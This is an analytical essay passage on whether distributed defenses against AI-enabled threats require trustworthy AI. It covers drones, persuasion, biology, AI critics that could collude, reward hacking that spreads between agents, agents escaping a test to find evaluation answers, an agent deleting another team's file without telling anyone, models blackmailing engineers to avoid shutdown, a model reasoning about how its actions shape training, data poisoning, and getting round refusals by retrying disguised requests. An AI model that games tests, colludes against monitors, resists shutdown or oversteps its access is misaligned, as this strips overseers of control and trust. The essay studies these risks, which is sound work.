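The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence about cheap automated weapons, and it shows them helping both attackers and defenders. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Because drones can spot and hit almost anything that moves near the front, large advances now bring very heavy losses. Russia captured only about 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. In this respect drones have favored defenders, as machine guns did on the Western Front.

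Drones have favored attackers far from the front. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at several air bases. American officials estimated that the attack hit as many as 20 warplanes, each worth far more than the drones.

Defenders often jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. AI weakens this defense by letting the drone steer itself for the last part of its flight. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. But automation helps defenders too. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, too much to spend on shooting down a drone worth perhaps $35,000, so Ukraine has developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars.

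### Mass persuasion

AI can change people's minds, though so far the effects are limited. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 AI models about political issues. Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. This is some evidence against the fear of personalized propaganda, but the study tested single conversations, while Amodei was worried about years of contact.

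The same ability can be used to correct falsehoods. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. However, these people had agreed to take part in a study, and someone who distrusts the source of a correction may never read it. The balance between attackers and defenders here probably depends more on who controls the models people talk to every day than on the models themselves.

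### Why success in software may not carry over to biology

The four fields differ in how quickly defenders can respond, what the response costs, and how much of the world it has to cover.

| Field | Speed of defense | Cost | Does defense have to work everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hours or days to write a fix, days to years to install it | Copying a fix is almost free, but testing and downtime are expensive | Usually not. A secure firm is fairly safe even if others are not |
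| Biology | Days to design a vaccine, months to test and make it | Far more to protect a population than to release a pathogen | Screening does. Clean air has to cover most places where people catch the disease |
| Drones | Weeks or months to adapt to a new type | Falling, as cheap interceptors replace missiles | It has to cover every valuable target |
| Persuasion | Minutes to write a reply, much longer to earn trust | Low for both sides | No, but it has to reach the people who were misled |

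Software is unusual because people made it and can remove a flaw from every copy they update. They can't rewrite the human body to remove whatever a virus exploits. Programmers can also specify precisely what a program should do and sometimes prove that it will do it. Biologists have no complete description of a cell, let alone a person, so they have to find out by experiment whether a vaccine is safe and works.

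AI can't save much time on a vaccine unless it speeds up trials and manufacturing, which depend on volunteers, factories and officials. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of 11 months.

Attackers in biology have to do slow physical work too, which is one reason for hope and may explain part of Hong and colleagues' result. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a contagious disease then spreads on its own. A company can often recover from a software attack by restoring its data from a backup and repairing the flaw, but deaths in a pandemic are permanent, so the most important biological defenses have to be in place before anyone attacks.

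Otto and SammyDMartin rate biology as strongly offense-dominant and computer security as moderately so, though they call these ratings speculative. They also argue that if winning in any one field is enough for a takeover, strong defenses in the others won't prevent it. That is true, but causing a pandemic is easier than ruling the people who survive it. A pandemic might be enough for an AI that doesn't need people, or for a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. A would-be dictator would also need to control computers, weapons and people, so good defenses in those fields could stop a dictator even if they did nothing to stop a pandemic.

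## Whether distributed security needs trustworthy AI

AI systems will probably design or run many of the defenses meant to stop a plague or a dictator. If people have to trust those systems, distributed security still requires alignment. Some defenses require much less trust than others because people can check the finished product instead of relying on what an AI will do later.

### Defenses that people can check

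Suppose an AI that wants to harm a bank offers it a program, along with a proof that the program never shows one customer's account to another. The bank can check the proof without knowing the AI's goals, by running it through a small program that rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Similarly, people who rely on Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries have to trust the checker and the description of the chip, but not Claude.

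A malicious AI could still cheat the bank by proving the wrong thing. If the specification omits backup copies, a valid proof won't protect them. So the bank needs a reviewer who can read the specification and isn't just another AI from the same supplier.

An air filter is easy to check too, because its owner can measure the particles in the air. An AI agent, unlike a filter, might behave well during the test and badly afterward. An agent that guards a power company's network has to read the traffic, decide what looks like an attack and disconnect machines, sometimes within seconds. The company could test the agent for a year without learning what it would do in an attack that nobody had thought to simulate.

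| Defense | How people can check it | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the checker | The checker, the specification and the chip |
| Air filter | Measure the air | Very little |
| Vaccine | Run a trial | That no rare or delayed harm escaped the trial |
| AI-written software fix | Test it and read the code | That it hides no new flaw |
| AI agent guarding a network | Test it and read its logs | Its behavior in situations nobody has tested |

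Engineers can move some defenses up this table. For example, they could let the agent propose changes to the network and have a simple, proven program block any change that would cut off a hospital. This greatly reduces the damage that a disloyal agent could do. But the agent could also do harm by failing to stop an attacker, and a list of forbidden actions won't prevent that.

Omissions are a problem even when the AI only gives advice. If an AI reports 99 flaws in a program, programmers can confirm every one of them, but they can't tell whether it found a hundredth and left it out. They can reduce this risk by asking several AI systems. If three systems each report any given flaw 90 percent of the time, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand, provided their omissions are independent.

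### Would the machines collude?

Eric Drexler, who proposed active shields, thinks people can get reliable work from AI systems without trusting any one of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pointed out that people usually imagine advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He would instead build a collection of separate services. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from part of that report, describes how such a collection could carry out a large project.

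Suppose a city wants to replace the computers that control its water supply. Several models compete to write plans, and others compete to find problems with them. People use the critics' advice to choose a plan. Specialized agents then do the work in small steps, on a fixed budget, while separate systems monitor them and report to the city.

If one of the planners hides a trapdoor in its plan, any one of the critics can expose it. Suppose each critic would keep quiet with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all of 20 critics keep quiet is

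0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12 percent

and with 50 critics it is about 0.5 percent. So even very unreliable critics can be useful in large numbers.

To keep the critics independent, Drexler recommends giving them different training, different and sometimes opposing tasks, and few ways to communicate. Each critic would also be a fixed model that starts every problem with no memory of the last one, so it couldn't repay a favor or punish a betrayal. Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since varied critics also catch more unintentional errors.

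Skeptics find this naive. They argue that 20 systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they could all do better by it. The systems might not even need to exchange messages, because each could work out how the others think and cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. If the skeptics are right, the calculation above is misleading, because all 20 critics would reach the same decision for the same reasons and so would be no safer than one.

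Drexler replies that nobody has shown that such collusion is inevitable. People would presumably stop using any AI they caught lying, so a system that didn't trust the others to keep lying would have a good reason to tell the truth first. Drexler also wants to use these systems to prepare defenses that would work against more dangerous AI, so the systems wouldn't have to stay honest forever.

Drexler's argument seems strong for a job like reviewing plans, where people can control what each system sees. It is weaker for AI agents that guard thousands of networks. Those agents will work best if they warn one another about new attacks, remember old ones and cooperate for years. These conditions are close to the ones Drexler lists as making collusion easier. Some people who accept the argument for large, varied groups expect it to fail when only two very capable systems are supposed to check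 each other.

The argument also depends on alignment. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* refers to "leveraging imperfect alignment" in the individual systems, and calls further progress on alignment extraordinarily important. If the trapdoor served the goals of all 20 critics and none had an incentive to report it, adding 30 more like them wouldn't help.

### Shared mistakes and contagious cheating

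AI systems can fail together without colluding. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on the output of other companies' models. When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer more often than if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose one flaw in 20 is of a kind that every model overlooks. The three systems looking for flaws would then miss about 5.1 percent of all flaws instead of 0.1 percent, and even a hundred systems would still miss 5 percent.

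Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could be honest and submit correct code or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 percent went on to cheat themselves, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

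Vaid then added an AI reviewer to read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, even though the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected it. A monitor that catches almost every violation may therefore fail to stop other agents from learning from the violations. Hiding rejected work from the other agents might help.

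Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the team's record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

These agents were copying one another, which is very different from conspiring against people, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat. This somewhat supports Drexler's advice to mix different systems, since an agent that doesn't copy can stop the cheating from spreading. However, Vaid notes that another team found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so buyers shouldn't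 assume that one company's agents are always more honest.

### How reliable today's models are

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each model, working as an agent, cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

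Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

Even at the best rate, 0.8 percent, an agent has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred such situations. Most real tasks probably offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios do, which would make the risk in daily use lower. But automated counts of cheating can be too low. The UK AI Security Institute treats its own counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor may miss some cheating.

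The ranking complicates the case for distributed security. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A town that wants a guard no company can switch off would have to choose an open-weight model, which for now would probably be less honest. If every town instead bought the most honest guard, they would all depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for protection.

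A low rate on a test doesn't rule out serious incidents. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Tests become less informative if a model changes its behavior because of them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of the safety organization Apollo Research report that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models through training. They explain that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them later. GLM-5.3 itself seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of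 reasoning about tests and rewards during training, but this is only their best guess.

They could spot the habit because GLM-5.3 wrote down its reasoning, but other models may write down less of theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity, though it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

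Developers would worry less about monitoring if good behavior in training reliably carried over to other situations, but it only sometimes does. In earlier fictional tests, AI models had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though the training concerned other people's choices. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but not the results of separate audits.

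Anthropic reports another encouraging experiment. After an extra stage of training, what a model learned from simple conversations carried over to a much more complicated test, in which it handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it.

But Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that worked well on particular tests of older models, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. Poor generalization would do the most damage during a rare and unfamiliar attack, when a guard matters most. Today's best models are probably reliable enough to work as guards alongside other defenses, but not to guard something vital alone.

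### What companies tell their models about power

AI systems with good values might also help prevent power concentration by refusing to help anyone seize power. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should think and act, says Claude should refuse such requests even if they come from Anthropic. Anthropic reasons that refusals by AI could take the place of refusals by soldiers and officials.

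Under the constitution, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Winning an election or making a better product is a fair way to gain power, but fraud and coercion are not. Helping with an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things that Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it. This rule limits only Claude's own actions and doesn't require it to look for coups and stop them.

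OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes its guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's firm boundaries and under human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. The 2025 version had already ruled out using the models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

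Both companies' models should refuse to plan an obvious coup, but they might differ when the purpose of a request is unclear. Suppose a president's aide asks for a list of officials likely to object to an emergency decree. The constitution gives Claude reason to ask whether the decree is a legitimate use of power. A model that follows OpenAI's approach would start from what the aide wants and refuse only if the request crossed one of OpenAI's boundaries or conflicted with another value, such as human agency. The difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because both companies give human oversight priority over the model's own moral judgment.

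A more serious weakness is that each company writes its own rules and can change them. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its mainline, general-access models, and that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Those might well include models for an army, where a refusal would matter most.

### Obedience or independent judgment

People who fear tyranny more than misaligned AI have reason to want AI systems with strong moral views of their own, because perfectly obedient systems would mostly serve people who already have power.

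The case for obedience is that developers may give an AI the wrong values. One critic of independent AI imagines an assistant trained never to write erotica. A superintelligence built from it might conclude that human sexuality is immoral and remove it from everybody. If the system lets people correct it, which alignment researchers call corrigibility, its developers can notice the mistake and retrain it. A system that trusts its own judgment may resist because, by its current values, retraining would make it worse.

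Supporters of obedience add that "don't interfere with retraining" is a much simpler rule than "do the right thing", since a system can follow it by doing nothing. This argument is convincing for today's models but less so for much more capable ones. A superintelligence that advised its owners every day could steer them away from retraining it without disobeying. To forbid this, developers would have to define where advice ends and manipulation begins, which requires many of the same judgments as teaching good values.

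The constitution takes a middle position by asking Claude to act as a conscientious objector. Claude may refuse an order that it considers wrong and say so openly, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. This suits the problem of coups fairly well, because a coup needs soldiers to act and may fail if they stay in their barracks. Mistakes would also do much less harm. If Claude wrongly suspects a plot, refusing to help will annoy a customer or delay a legitimate operation, while attacking the government's computers could start a war.

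However, if a model acting as a conscientious objector starts each conversation without memories, plotters can easily get around its refusals by trying repeatedly. Suppose it refuses a disguised request to help with a coup 95 percent of the time. Plotters who try a hundred different disguises have more than a 99 percent chance of getting its help at least once, if the attempts are independent. A human officer would become suspicious long before the hundredth request. Drexler wanted models without memory because they would find it harder to collude, but the lack of memory would also make it harder for them to notice repeated attempts to manipulate them. Separate monitors could keep track of the requests, provided that the plotters don't control the monitors.

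Retraining is the larger problem, because an AI that refuses orders on moral grounds but never resists retraining will stop refusing once the wrong person retrains it. Its refusals can therefore limit a ruler's power only if the ruler can't alter the model.

### Protecting a model's values

Changing a model's values can be cheap, as Kevin Esvelt found with an open-weight model. An AI company's staff could add hidden loyalties, and an outsider might also be able to tamper with the training data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 percent of the data made models dishonest across different subjects.

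Careful developers can make this harder. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple tricks that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models, though their employer makes Claude. They could also only send requests to Claude, whereas a thief with a copy of the model's parameters could retrain it, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The constitution asks Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authorization, but a competent thief would train that behavior out early on.

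A well-aligned model can thus become misaligned if the wrong people get control of it, so alignment depends on security at least as much as distributed security depends on alignment. This partly supports people who put security first, but security can only preserve the values a model already has, including any that its developers got wrong.

People could check some of this protection without trusting anyone. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one of a model's parameters would produce a different number. Independent auditors could publish the fingerprint of a model they had examined, and an army or a hospital could confirm that its own copy matched. The fingerprint would reveal any later tampering, but not a hidden loyalty that the auditors had missed. It would also be of little use to customers who use a model over the internet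 and never see the file.

Somebody still has to be able to change the model legitimately. A company could require approval from three independent parties, such as its own safety team, an outside auditor and a court, before anyone retrains a model that guards a hospital or power station. If each party had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be one in a thousand. But each would also have a veto, so the chance that at least one corrupt party could block an honest repair would be about 27 percent. It would be safer to require all three approvals for retraining but let any one party switch the model off. The hospital or power station would then need a way to keep running without it.
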